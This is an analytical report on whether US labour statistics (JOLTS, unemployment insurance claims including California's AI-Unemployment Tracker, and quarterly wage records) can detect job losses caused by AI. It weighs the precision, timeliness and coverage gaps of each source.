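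The Bureau collects answers for 11 to 17 business days before making its first estimate. It keeps collecting for about 45 days in total and publishes a revised figure with the next month's release. Each year it also revises the previous five years of figures. October 2026 figures came out on 1 December, so layoffs that month took one to two months to appear. By comparison, layoffs take an average of nearly 20 months to appear in the Displaced Worker Supplement.

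### How large a rise JOLTS could detect

Employers laid off or discharged 1.6 million people in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Summary* (2026). The standard error for a month's layoffs is 89,892 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Median standard errors for 2025 by industry and census region*). At the Bureau's usual 90 percent confidence level, the margin of error is about 148,000 either way, or 9 percent of October's total.

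Analysts usually count the job cuts that employers attribute to AI by compiling company announcements. If employers announced 10,000 such cuts in a month and all of them took place that month, they would make up 0.6 percent of October's layoffs. The Bureau's routine revision to September's layoffs was larger, at 16,000.

A change between two months has its own margin of error because both months' figures contain error. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Layoffs and discharges estimated rate and level changes* (2026), layoffs rose by 153,000 from February to March 2026, less than the 237,000 needed for statistical significance. If other layoffs stayed the same, AI-attributed cuts would have to jump from 10,000 to nearly 250,000 in a single month to cause a significant rise in the national total.

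Comparing a month with the same month a year earlier helps only a little, since the smallest detectable change was 219,000 layoffs in April 2026. Comparing annual averages would work better, and could detect a rise of about 60,000 layoffs a month if the monthly errors were independent. But the errors are not independent, because most workplaces stay in the sample for three years. Annual averages are also much less timely than the monthly figures.

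Individual industries have lower thresholds. The table combines standard errors for 2025, thresholds from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' tables for May 2026, and response rates for April 2022.

| Industry | Standard error of monthly layoffs | Smallest significant monthly change | Response rate, unweighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All industries | 89,900 | 237,000 | 37% |
| Information | 9,400 | 20,000 | 24% |
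| Finance and insurance | 7,500 | 18,000 | 31% |
| Manufacturing | 13,800 | 33,000 | 37% |
| Health care and social assistance | 23,200 | 54,000 | 39% |

In October 2026 layoffs in the information industry rose by 25,000, enough to pass the Bureau's threshold for statistical significance. An early-warning statistic should pick up this kind of change, but it is weak evidence on its own. The Bureau tests about 19 industries at the 90 percent level, so we would expect about two to pass by chance even in a month when nothing had changed. Three passed in October, and layoffs fell in one of those.

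### Industries without occupations

Even if the rise in layoffs in the information sector is real, JOLTS cannot show whether the workers were programmers, customer service representatives or cable installers, because it does not record occupations. It also does not record the reasons for layoffs.

Industry categories describe what businesses produce, and most industries employ people in a mix of occupations. If an insurer lays off 50 claims clerks and hires 50 nurses to review medical claims, JOLTS records 50 layoffs and 50 hires in finance and insurance. It would record the same figures if the insurer laid off 50 nurses and hired 50 clerks.

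Work can also move between industries without changing. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes how factories contracted out production work to staffing companies in the 1990s. So many jobs moved that manufacturing production jobs appeared to rise or fall depending on whether they were included. Companies that now hand customer service to an outside firm running AI software could cause the same confusion.

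JOLTS does not break its figures down by occupation, so it is easy to read too much into them in either direction. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reported the October figures for Axios under a headline about openings jumping in "AI-vulnerable fields". Finance and insurance gained 162,000 openings, but an industry's vulnerability to AI depends on the jobs in it, and the new openings could have been for branch managers, fraud investigators or AI engineers. The same release also showed the rise in information-sector layoffs, which could have supported the opposite headline.

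### Matching openings to occupations

Researchers can use other sources to estimate the occupations missing from JOLTS. In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Federal Reserve Board economists Ahn and Carollo (2026) combined JOLTS with the CPS and with job advertisements collected by the data company Lightcast. They divided each industry's JOLTS openings among occupations according to each occupation's share of the industry's advertisements. If an industry had 400,000 openings and 10 percent of its advertisements were for customer service representatives, they would assign 40,000 openings to that occupation.

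The study measures layoffs and hiring by following people in the Current Population Survey from one month to the next between 2012 and May 2026. It gives each person an exposure score based on occupation, using the beta measure from Eloundou and colleagues, and an adoption score based on industry, which is the share of job advertisements that mention AI or machine-learning skills. It measures adoption by industry because the people who install AI are often not the people it replaces. For example, a company may advertise for software engineers to build a chatbot that takes over from its customer service staff.

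Unemployment rose 1.4 percentage points after the end of 2022 among workers in the most exposed occupations, where AI could speed up at least three-quarters of tasks. It rose only 0.4 points in the two least exposed groups. Less exposed workers normally suffer more in a downturn, so Ahn and Carollo argue that an ordinary slowdown does not explain the pattern.

Most of the increase came from unemployed people taking longer to find work. The monthly chance of finding a job fell persistently for the most exposed group, and by more than for other groups, while the rate at which employed people became unemployed rose only slightly. Workers in every group also switched employers less often than before, but the decline was largest among the most exposed workers and among those who combined high exposure with high adoption. From about 2025, the most exposed workers who stayed with their employer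 became more likely to report that their duties had changed.

These results agree with Anthropic's finding that fewer young people were starting exposed jobs, and they cover a broader group of workers. They also suggest that an alarm based on JOLTS layoffs would not have gone off, even with perfect data on occupations, because most of the change did not happen through layoffs.

The evidence that AI caused the change is weaker. Ahn and Carollo found that in 2023–2026, unemployed people with high exposure and high adoption were 7.7 percentage points less likely to find a job in a given month than those low on both, controlling for age, sex, education and the balance of openings to job seekers. But this compares two groups after language models arrived, not the same group before and after. Since 2012, the gap has averaged 5.6 points without those controls. Much of the 7.7-point gap probably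 reflects long-standing differences, such as specialised professionals taking longer to find jobs.

Another difficulty is that the membership of the high-adoption group changes over time. Ahn and Carollo set the cutoff at the average level of adoption in 2025, so industries joined the group as their adoption rose, and some of the change in the group's results may come from these newcomers. Grouping by exposure alone avoids this problem because an occupation's score never changes, but the top group has only 4 percent of the labour force. Judging by the sample size, that group includes around 40 unemployed people in the sample each month. Ahn and Carollo smooth the results with 12-month averages, which makes the trend clearer but also makes it harder to give an early warning.

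Ahn and Carollo estimate that language models have raised the natural rate of unemployment, which excludes the effects of business cycles, by about 0.2 percentage points. That is more than 300,000 people, but they stress that the estimate is very uncertain. They also found signs that hiring and job switching among highly exposed workers were recovering in the first half of 2026. If the recovery lasts, temporary caution among employers would become a better explanation than permanent replacement by AI.

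### What other employer surveys add

The payroll survey, formally the Current Employment Statistics, is the source of the monthly job-growth figure in the news. It covers about 650,000 workplaces, roughly 30 times as many as JOLTS, and reports employment by industry less than a month later. It is better than JOLTS at showing that an industry is shrinking, but it shows only the net change, so a decline could come from layoffs or from employers not replacing people who leave. Users told GAO that occasional large revisions make the monthly jobs report less useful for timely decisions.

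The Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics survey has the occupational detail that both of these surveys lack, but each yearly estimate pools three years of answers. If each year counted equally and the number of customer service representatives fell by 9 percent in the latest year, the published total would fall by about 3 percent. The Congressional Research Service advises using the survey only for changes over three-year periods, which makes it useful for confirming a decline but too slow for detecting one early.

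New occupations take even longer to appear in the official list. Data scientists got their own category only in 2018, and the next revision is due in 2028. Until then, work that AI creates may be scattered among the "all other" categories, while job losses appear under existing job titles.

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the only one of these surveys with questions about AI. In 2025 the Bureau supplemented its yes-or-no measure of adoption with questions about how firms use AI and whether it is increasing or decreasing their total employment. Ahn and Carollo report that more firms use AI to assist workers than to automate tasks fully. They also cite a New York Fed survey in which firms were more likely to retrain workers in exposed occupations than to lay them off.

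The Census Bureau's employment question is the closest thing to an official monthly measure of AI's effect on jobs, but it counts firms rather than jobs. A shop that cuts one of its 10 staff counts as one firm reporting a decrease, and so does a bank that cuts 5,000. To estimate jobs lost, the Bureau would need to ask how many jobs each firm cut, or link the answers to firms' payroll records. Linking would also show whether firms that report a decrease actually shrank. Response rates are lower than in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employer surveys, which adds to the uncertainty.

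A firm's answer also leaves out how its use of AI affects jobs at its competitors. If an online tax service uses AI to cut its prices and a local accountant loses clients, the accountant may lay off an assistant without using AI at all. She would truthfully report that her own use of AI had not reduced employment.

Such an omission can be large. From 2004 to 2011, the Bureau of Labor Statistics asked employers why they had made mass layoffs, and they attributed an average of 11,000 job losses a year to moving work abroad. Later studies, which compared industries by their exposure to imports, associated Chinese imports with the loss of about 76,000 manufacturing jobs a year over the same period. The two figures are not fully comparable, because a factory can lose business to imports without moving work abroad. AI could produce a similar gap between the job losses employers attribute to it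 and those it causes.

### Job postings and missing jobs

Job postings might reveal a change in hiring plans sooner than any survey. The National Labor Exchange, a database run by state workforce agencies and an employers' association, collects postings daily from company websites and state job banks. Analysts can use the job titles to track customer service openings separately from other openings in the same industry. The exchange's research arm already produces monthly estimates of openings by combining the postings with JOLTS data.

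Employers post no advertisement when they fill a job through a referral, word of mouth or an internal promotion. One advertisement may cover 20 identical vacancies. A fall in postings can mean that employers are hiring less or that they have changed how they recruit.

Some postings advertise jobs that the employer never means to fill. Beech cites a 2024 analysis in which these "ghost" postings made up 18 to 22 percent of online listings. If the ghost share rose from 18 to 22 percent while total postings stayed at 1,000, real vacancies would fall from 820 to 780, or about 5 percent. JOLTS counts an opening only if the work exists, it could start within 30 days, and the employer is actively recruiting from outside. Employers who answer accurately would leave out ghost postings, so a widening gap between postings and JOLTS openings could be a sign that postings had become less reliable.

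Neither source records a job that an employer decided not to create. In a November 2026 report, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs*, RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, estimated that there were 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. They attribute the gap to people who were never hired, not to layoffs, and name AI as a possible cause.

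The fall of 700,000 is a change in measured employment, but the estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs also depends on the assumed trend. In a workforce of 40 million, assuming growth of 1.5 percent a year instead of 1 percent would add about 1.5 million expected jobs after seven years. The pre-pandemic years were also a long expansion with low interest rates, so their growth rate may be too high a standard for 2026. The estimate is a good reason to watch white-collar hiring, but it would make a poor early-warning statistic because the rising trend alone could increase the number of missing jobs every year.

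### Adding occupations to JOLTS

The senators suggested that JOLTS collect the occupations and wages of people hired and people leaving, which would address the survey's main weakness. JOLTS would then be the only source that separates layoffs from quits within an occupation and publishes the results about five weeks after the month ends.

The Foundation for American Innovation opposes the idea because it would give employers more work, could reduce response rates further and would still rely on a small sample. The Bureau's figures support the first objection. The average workplace in the 2021 sample had about 811 employees, because the survey deliberately includes many large ones. At October 2026 rates, a workplace of that size would hire about 28 people a month and lose about 27. The employer would have to look up about 55 job titles and wages for a form that now takes 10 minutes.

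The small sample is also a serious problem. The information industry has about 3 million workers, close to the 2.8 million customer service representatives, so it gives a rough idea of how precise an estimate for a single occupation might be. In 2021 the standard error of the industry's layoff rate averaged 37 percent of the estimate, above the 30 percent that the Bureau treats as a reasonable limit. With an error that size, layoffs of customer service representatives could rise by half without a statistically significant change in the estimates.

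The Foundation would prefer states to add occupations to the quarterly wage records that nearly all employers already file. Those records would be far better for tracking individual occupations, but they are slower and do not show why a worker left.

A smaller addition to JOLTS might still be worthwhile. The Bureau could ask employers only about layoffs, which would average eight people a month at that same workplace, and have them sort those people into a few broad groups, such as clerical, customer service and computer jobs. Employers would not need to report wages or exact job titles. Because most workplaces leave the sample after three years, the Bureau could try the question on half of each year's new entrants and check whether that half stops responding sooner than the other.

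## Unemployment insurance claims

States ask people who apply for unemployment insurance about their occupations, which JOLTS does not ask employers about. In California, applicants pick their last occupation from a menu, often within days of losing the job.

### From layoff to published count

A laid-off worker applies to the state, which records the application as an initial claim. The state then checks that the worker had earned enough beforehand and lost the job through no fault of their own. California pays eligible workers up to half of their previous weekly earnings, to a maximum of $450 a week, for up to 26 weeks. The states send their counts of initial claims to the Department of Labor, which publishes a national total every Thursday for the week that ended the previous Saturday.

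Initial unemployment claims are the fastest official count of actual job losses. A worker who lost a job on Monday 18 May 2026 and applied that week was counted in the total published on 28 May, ten days later. That week's total was 215,000, up 5,000 from the week before, according to Haver Analytics' *U.S. Initial Unemployment Claims Rose in the Week of May 23* (2026). The Labor Department revised the previous week's total by only 1,000. Claims are also a full count of applications, so they have no sampling error.

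The weekly totals are too broad to reveal job losses from AI. They aren't broken down by occupation, and they fluctuate a lot. By mid-September the weekly figure was down to 196,000, as Vacar (2026) reported in *Unemployment claims drop to lowest since mid-July, though public anxiety remains*. If AI caused 10,000 extra layoffs in a month and all those workers applied, initial claims would rise by about 2,300 a week, less than half the unremarkable rise in late May.

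The Department also publishes continuing claims, the number of people drawing benefits in a given week. In *What Unemployment Insurance Claims Can — and Cannot — Tell Us*, Macaluso (2026) of the Richmond Fed warns against treating initial and continuing claims as the same measure. Initial claims count people filing for benefits, while continuing claims also rise when people stay on benefits longer. Initial claims therefore track displacement more closely, but imperfectly, because someone who returns to work for a while and then reopens an old claim adds another initial claim.

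States hold much more detail than the weekly totals contain. Every month they send the Department of Labor the ETA 203 form, which divides continuing claimants into 22 major occupation groups. Individual claim records can also show each claimant's more detailed occupation, education, age, county and last industry.

### How California sorts its claims

In June 2026 California became the first state to track claims by AI exposure. The California Policy Lab, a research institute at the University of California, built the California AI-Unemployment Tracker with data from the state's Employment Development Department. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) explain the method in *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*.

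Claimants pick their occupation from the menu, and nobody verifies the choice. The tracker gives that occupation two exposure scores, a potential score called beta and an observed score based on use of Claude. It then sorts the claims into three groups. A beta of 0.49 or more is high exposure, and a beta below 0.12 is low. Customer service representatives and software developers are in the high group, and truck drivers and nursing assistants are in the low group.

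The cut-offs are meant to mark the top and bottom quarters of scores, but in 2023–2025 the high group made up 30 percent of claims on the potential measure and 38 percent on the observed one.

The researchers count each group's claims by month and average each month with the two before it. This smooths out noise but delays the signal. If claims suddenly rose by 9 percent and stayed there, the average would rise by only 3 percent in the first month and wouldn't reach the full 9 percent until the third.

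Matching occupations to exposure scores also introduces errors. California's claims record occupations with three-digit codes from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, an old federal classification, while the scores use a newer, finer one. When one old code covers several occupations in the newer classification, the tracker averages their scores, weighted by how many Californians worked in each in May 2021.

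The technical appendix by Hyman and colleagues gives the example of code 219, "computing and account-recording occupations". It covers bookkeeping clerks, who have an exposure score of 0.80, general office clerks, who score 0.58, and stock clerks and order fillers, who score only 0.18 and make up a fifth of the weight in the average. That average is 0.53, just above the cut-off, so the tracker treats everyone with the code as highly exposed. If a warehouse lays off its stock clerks and they choose an occupation under this code, their claims will look like a possible effect of AI.

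The observed score has a different weakness. It sorts Claude conversations from December 2024 and January 2025 by task, so it measures an occupation's share of Claude use rather than how much of the occupation's work AI does. Data entry keyers accounted for only 0.02 percent of that use, but Anthropic's newer measure ranks them among the three most exposed occupations. Hyman and colleagues repeated the main comparison with the newer measure and again found no break in the trend for any exposure group.

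### What the tracker has found

Claims from exposed occupations did not surge statewide through May 2026. Claims from the high-, moderate- and low-exposure groups moved roughly in parallel before the pandemic and after ChatGPT's release. The high-exposure group's share rose from 27.8 percent in 2017–2019 to 30.3 percent in 2023–2025, but Hyman and colleagues did not find a statistically significant increase.

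Even a significant increase would be hard to interpret, because the tracker counts claims without dividing them by the number of people in each occupation. The high group's share of claims grew by 9 percent, but this would also have happened if its share of jobs had grown by 9 percent and no one's risk of losing a job had changed.

Claims rose clearly in some smaller groups. Among people with a bachelor's degree, claims from highly exposed occupations rose from about 13,000 a month in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023. They were still about 16,000 in May 2026, above their pre-pandemic level. Claims from graduates in less exposed occupations rose by less.

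In the San Francisco Bay Area, claims from occupations highly exposed to AI rose by more than 50 percent after ChatGPT's release and stayed high compared with the rest of the state. Claims also rose sharply in 2023 in information and professional services, two industries with many technology workers, and stayed high afterwards in professional services.

We would expect AI to cost people jobs first in these places, but employers there also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. The average AI exposure of Bay Area claims began rising several months before ChatGPT came out. Hyman and colleagues think the pandemic is a less convincing explanation for claims that were still high in 2025 and 2026, but they do not attribute the increases to AI.

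The comparisons between groups have no standard errors because each uses a single number per group per month, which is not enough to estimate them in the usual way. Hyman and colleagues describe the comparisons as an accounting exercise. A statistic meant to trigger a response would need some measure of how often differences this large arise without AI, especially since the tracker covers so many subgroups that a few will stand out by chance.

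The monthly updates since then have shown little change. The table gives the three-month averages for highly exposed occupations from California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026), and their change from the previous month.

| Month of data | Scheduled release | Potential measure | Observed measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2026 | 13 August | 52,800 (+1.0%) | 72,500 (+3.1%) |
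| August 2026 | 17 September | 52,200 (−1.2%) | 71,800 (−1.0%) |
| September 2026 | 15 October | 49,900 (−4.4%) | 65,300 (−9.1%) |
| October 2026, seasonally adjusted | 12 November | 49,800 (−1.3%) | 64,500 (−2.0%) |

The sharp drop in September is misleading because those figures are not seasonally adjusted. The headline sentence of the same update reported a modest increase in adjusted claims.

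October's decrease came as the job market was improving statewide. California's unemployment rate had fallen for 11 months in a row, to 5.0 percent, according to Newsroom America's *California Added 148,700 Jobs in 2026 as Unemployment Fell* (2026). In a market like that, claims from exposed occupations could fall even while some people were losing jobs to AI. The high group's share of all claims is therefore a better guide than its number of claims.

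### The test on six mass layoffs

To test whether the tracker could detect AI layoffs, Hyman and colleagues chose six large employers that had publicly announced "AI-driven" mass layoffs between March 2024 and April 2025. They took the planned layoff dates from WARN notices and counted initial claims from those employers' workers in the ten weeks before and after each date.

Before the layoffs, the six employers together accounted for about 100 claims a week from ordinary turnover. Claims jumped in the week of the layoffs and stayed high in the following weeks, with a disproportionate number from highly exposed occupations. After subtracting normal turnover, the researchers estimate that about 58 percent of the affected workers filed within ten weeks. Confidentiality rules prevent them from publishing figures for each employer.

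Most of the well-paid office workers in the test applied for benefits of $450 a week, which answers a common objection to using claims, that such workers would not bother. The test also shows that a large layoff appears in the claims data almost immediately.

The study does not show that AI caused the layoffs, because claims would have risen in the same way whatever the reason. The evidence that AI was the cause comes from employers' statements and press reports, and a company may prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales. The researchers also knew which employers to check and when, so they were not looking for an unknown event.

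Scattered cuts are much harder to detect. Suppose AI led employers across California to lay off 3,000 highly exposed workers a month, a few at each firm. If 58 percent of them filed, there would be about 1,700 extra claims a month, or 3.5 percent of the high group's total on the potential measure. In July 2026 the high group's claims rose by 3.1 percent on the observed measure, and the California Policy Lab considered this within the range of recent fluctuations. So a loss of 36,000 jobs a year might not stand out. The filing rate would probably also be lower than 58 percent, because state staff often visit workplaces to explain how to apply after a mass layoff, but not after a single worker is laid off.

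### Exposure scores and claims before ChatGPT

The tracker works only if exposure scores are related to who claims benefits. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025) tested this in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, using monthly claims data from every state for 2010 to 2020. For each occupation group, state and month, they calculated an "unemployment risk", the number of people receiving benefits as a share of all those either receiving benefits or employed. If a state had 2,000 office workers on benefits and 98,000 in work, the risk would be 2 percent. Unlike the tracker, this measure corrects for the size of each occupation.

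The best single published exposure score explained 10.7 percent of the variation in this risk, and a well-known one by Frey and Osborne explained 0.1 percent. All the scores together explained 29.8 percent. A model with education, skills, state, year and season but no exposure scores explained 57.4 percent, and adding the scores raised this to 75.5 percent.

Frank and colleagues interpret the extra 18.1 points as evidence that technology contributes to unemployment risk, though they acknowledge that they cannot establish cause. The evidence seems weaker than their interpretation implies.

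The scores are the same in every month, so they cannot explain why an occupation's risk rises or falls over time. They can describe lasting differences between occupations, and a dozen scores can describe many of them when there are only 22 groups. Construction workers, for example, claim benefits more often than lawyers for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the weather.

The study is more useful as a warning against relying on one score, but it also gives a baseline. In the combined model, the language-model score by Eloundou and colleagues had a small negative weight, so the occupations most exposed to language models had slightly lower unemployment risk, other things being equal. A tracker therefore has to look for a change in exposed workers' risk, because slightly lower risk is normal for them.

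In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) extended the same measure to October 2025. Exposed workers' usual advantage began to shrink in early 2022, before ChatGPT's launch. It shrank sharply and disappeared in some quarters of 2023–2025. Nationally, the risk did not keep worsening after the launch, but it rose for computer and mathematical workers in a few states, including California. The California result fits the tracker's results for technology industries, but both come from the same state's claims, so they are not independent evidence.

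### People who never file

Only about a quarter to a third of unemployed people draw benefits, according to Macaluso. Some of the rest are not eligible. Self-employed and gig workers usually have no employer paying into the system for them, new graduates and others entering the workforce often lack the earnings history to qualify, and immigration status disqualifies some people.

Almost 75 percent of potentially eligible unemployed people had not applied for unemployment insurance, according to a 2022 Bureau of Labor Statistics finding cited in Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, which attributes this to confusing rules and a complicated application process. The 58 percent in California's test is much higher than the roughly 25 percent who did apply, probably because staff at large employers tend to have steady earnings and clear evidence of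 a layoff.

The gap matters most for young workers, because someone who was never hired for a job cannot claim for losing it. The tracker's charts leave out claimants aged 16 to 25 because their numbers are too noisy, though the downloadable data include them. Hyman and colleagues found no disproportionate rise in claims by younger people, but because so few young people claim, this is weak evidence that AI has not hurt their employment.

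Workers who find a new job quickly often don't file for unemployment insurance. This is less of a problem for a programme that helps people who stay unemployed, but it makes the trend in claims harder to interpret. If employers lay off 10,000 people and 40 percent file, there are 4,000 claims. If new jobs become scarcer and 50 percent file, claims rise by 25 percent to 5,000 with the same number of layoffs.

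### Whether claims rise with unemployment

A more serious worry is that claims no longer rise with unemployment. The National Employment Law Project (NELP), a workers' advocacy group, made this case in *UI Benefits Have Not Kept Up With the Rise in Unemployment* (2026). Between January 2025 and February 2026, the number of unemployed people rose by nearly 700,000, to 7.57 million. Yet about 1.85 million people were drawing state benefits at the end of February, the same as a year earlier, and new claims were slightly lower. NELP blames the benefit system as much as the economy.

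A simpler explanation for much of the national pattern is that unemployment rose without many extra layoffs. Employ America's *It Wasn't a Recession* (2026) attributes the rise in the unemployment rate partly to more people aged 30 to 64 joining the labour force, and finds the real weakness concentrated among people aged 16 to 29. Neither group would produce many claims. The Associated Press (2026) likewise took the low number of claims in May as a sign that most companies were avoiding layoffs but hiring little.

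Macaluso reached a compatible result by separating people joining the unemployment rolls from people leaving them. Continuing claims fell by 149,000 between August 2025 and June 2026, and 142,000 of that drop came from fewer people joining. People did not leave any faster, but the share of leavers who had run out of benefits rose from 3.3 percent in 2022 to 7.3 percent in the year to June 2026.

The state figures that NELP lists are more troubling, because they show almost no relationship between the change in unemployment over 2025 and the change in continuing claims. Claims rose in 8 of the 15 places (14 states and the District of Columbia) where the unemployment rate went up by half a percentage point or more, and in 7 of the 14 states where it fell. Unemployment rose by 0.9 points in both Oregon and Florida, but claims rose by 17.9 percent in Oregon and fell by 12.8 percent in Florida.

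Part of the mismatch comes from the use of continuing claims. Florida pays benefits for only 12 weeks, so people there drop out of the count quickly whether or not they have found work. State unemployment rates also contain survey error. Benefit duration does not affect initial claims, which is a good reason for California to use them, but they still depend on how easy it is to apply. The evidence shows that a flat claims series cannot rule out a worsening job market and that comparing claims between states is risky, but it does not show that laid-off workers have stopped filing.

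### What a second state would need

To copy the tracker, a state would need an occupation code on each claim, a table linking those codes to the occupations that have exposure scores, and employment figures to use as weights. The scores, the employment figures and California's link between old and new codes are public. A state that already uses the modern classification could skip the averaging that put stock clerks in the high group.

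Another state building a similar tracker would also need several years of past claims. California's series starts in 2017, and its trend charts leave out March 2020 to January 2022 because the surge in pandemic claims would obscure other changes. The tracker has therefore never covered an ordinary recession, and nobody knows how the high group's share of claims would change in one. A state with usable records from 2008 could examine how that share changed during a recession.

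The agency would then have to agree on privacy rules with whoever analyses the data, hide very small counts, adjust for seasonal patterns and revise earlier months as late claims come in. California usually publishes each month's data about two weeks after the month ends.

The ETA 203 is a cheaper option because every state is already supposed to file it. But its 22 occupation groups are broad, and one of them combines customer service representatives with all other office support workers. It counts continuing claims, so people disappear from it when their benefits run out. Frank and colleagues found that California, Connecticut, Delaware and Nebraska account for most of the gaps in its occupation data.

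Small states would have to settle for less detail. California had about 16,000 claims a month from highly exposed people with bachelor's degrees in May 2026. A state with one-fiftieth as many would have about 320, and chance alone could move a single month's count by 9 percent in either direction. Neighbouring states could pool their claims to reduce this noise if they classified occupations the same way.

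## Quarterly wage records

The unemployment insurance (UI) system has a record of nearly every employee in the country, even though most unemployed people never draw benefits. Employers fund UI through a payroll tax, and each quarter they report to the state whom they employed and how much they paid each person.

### From one filing to three products

The quarterly filing has two parts. One gives figures for the whole business, including the number of people on the payroll each month and total wages. The other, called the wage record, lists every worker's Social Security number and pay for the quarter.

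The Bureau of Labor Statistics' Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages adds up the totals by county and detailed industry. It counted 154.8 million jobs in March 2026, according to the bureau's *County Employment and Wages* (2026). By the bureau's count, jobs under the unemployment insurance (UI) system made up 97.1 percent of nonfarm payroll employment in 2019. The law requires employers to file, so the census doesn't have the response problems of the surveys. More than 90 percent of workplaces, with about 96 percent of employment, report in a typical quarter, and the bureau estimates the rest. The workplaces that don't report are mostly small. In Hawaii, only 77 percent of workplaces reported for the last quarter of 2025, but they had 98 percent of the state's jobs.

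The second product, Business Employment Dynamics, links each private workplace's totals from one quarter to the next. If a call centre has 100 employees in December and 80 in March, the difference of 20 counts toward "gross job losses". Jobs added at workplaces that grow or open count toward "gross job gains". In the fourth quarter of 2025, losses were 7.2 million, or 5.5 percent of private employment, and gains were 7.8 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026).

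Gross job losses differ from displacement. The call centre adds 20 to the count whether it laid off 20 agents or did not replace 20 who quit. This is therefore one of the few series that captures workers who leave and aren't replaced, but it can't separate them from layoffs. It also misses a workplace that replaces 20 agents with 20 engineers, because total headcount doesn't change.

The Census Bureau's Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics programme links each worker's wage records across employers and quarters and adds age, sex and education. Its public tables, the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, give hires, separations, employment and earnings by place, industry and type of worker. The national tables cover only private employers and broad industry sectors, according to the Census Bureau, so detailed analysis has to start from the state tables.

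### One layoff, followed to publication

Suppose a call centre lays off an agent on 17 February 2026 and does not replace her. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the quarterly census counts everyone an employer paid for the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, so the agent first drops out of the count in March. Her employer files the first-quarter report in April.

The Quarterly Workforce Indicators cannot show that the agent lost her job until second-quarter data are available, because she still had earnings from the call centre in the first quarter. If the employer pays her severance in April and includes it in the wage record, she will seem to have stayed until the second quarter.

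These tables also come out more slowly. Beech put the lag at four to six months, but in September 2026 the newest national figures were for the third quarter of 2025 and the newest state figures were for the fourth, according to Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Releases 2026 Q3 Quarterly Workforce Indicators Data* (2026). That is a lag of about twelve months for national figures and nine for state figures. The last two rows of the table assume that these lags continue.

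| Product | What shows the layoff | Publication date | Time since the layoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages | One job fewer in her county and industry | 28 August 2026 | 6 months |
| Business Employment Dynamics | One more job lost at a shrinking workplace | 28 October 2026 | 8 months |
| Quarterly Workforce Indicators, state | One more separation in her industry and age group | About March 2027 | 13 months |
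| Quarterly Workforce Indicators, national | The same, in a broad industry sector | About June 2027 | 16 months |

Most of this delay came after the filing deadline. The quarter ended six weeks after the layoff, and employers then had about a month to file. Collecting late reports, checking the data and publishing it took the remaining four months before the August release. Even then, the figures on the Bureau of Labor Statistics website are provisional. The Bureau finalises a year's data only when it publishes the first quarter of the following year.

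### What near-complete coverage buys

The main advantage of quarterly wage records is their detail on small groups. Construction companies hired 213,177 women in the second quarter of 2025, about 10,000 (4.48 percent) fewer than a year earlier. In the CPS, a difference of 10,000 represents about three respondents. The published employment and payroll figures from the linked records are very accurate for groups as small as ten jobs.

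Local detail can also help explain a fall in employment. In Arlington, Virginia, employment in professional and business services, an industry with many AI-exposed jobs, dropped by 3,563, or 5.6 percent, in the year to March 2026. Federal cutbacks seem a likelier cause than AI, because many Arlington firms depend on federal contracts and government employment across the river in Washington fell by 25,704 over the same year. A national comparison of exposed and unexposed workers would mix Arlington's losses with everyone else's.

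The census is also a useful check on benefit claims. Claims from exposed occupations in the San Francisco Bay Area rose after ChatGPT's release and stayed high. Whatever caused the rise, local employers still added jobs overall. In the year to March 2026, total employment grew by 2.0 percent in San Francisco and 1.5 percent in Santa Clara County, compared with 0.1 percent nationally.

Researchers can use the linked records to follow a person after a job loss. The call-centre agent might earn $11,000 a quarter before the layoff, nothing in the second quarter and $8,500 from a different employer in the third. The Displaced Worker Supplement collects old and new pay only once, up to three years later, from workers' memory. Wage records have the employer's figure for every quarter before and after the loss, which is why evaluators of retraining programmes use them. They also show whether the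 agent went straight to another employer, and in which industry.

### What the records leave out

Employers in most states do not report what job each worker does, so any measure of AI exposure has to apply to whole industries, as it does with JOLTS.

The records also lack hours in most states. If a worker's quarterly pay falls from $11,000 to $8,500, the employer may have cut her wage or her shifts. The records also omit the reason for a separation, so a layoff looks the same as a resignation.

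The records exclude self-employed people and some smaller groups, such as most railroad employees and workers for religious organisations. A laid-off agent who becomes a freelance bookkeeper disappears from the records, as she would if she were unemployed, back at school or retired.

Because of this last gap, a series built only on payrolls could overstate the net loss of work from AI for some time. Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* that payroll data pick up cuts at existing firms promptly but new work late, because a founder may work for years before putting anyone on a payroll.

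Esposito and Zhang, who work at the AI company micro1, also compared job gains and losses at workplaces up to the first quarter of 2026 with how exposed each industry was to language models. They found no relationship. They point out that their model predicts this result if firms adopt AI gradually, but that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on payrolls. In the model, a seven-year adoption lowers paid hours by about a quarter of a percent at the worst point. A quarter of a percent of 154.8 million jobs is about 390,000, while private workplaces ordinarily shed more than 7 million jobs every quarter.

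### Young workers' hiring after ChatGPT

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, gets a clearer result by studying a narrower group, workers aged 22 to 24. It uses the Quarterly Workforce Indicators and sorts each combination of industry and state into one of five groups by AI exposure. It then tracks hiring, separations and employment in each group before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

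Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 12 percent over the next ten quarters, after statistical adjustment, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. Most of the fall came from employers hiring fewer people rather than from young workers losing their jobs. This agrees with Anthropic's finding on job starts, which was based on a few thousand interviews, whereas these administrative records cover nearly all employers.

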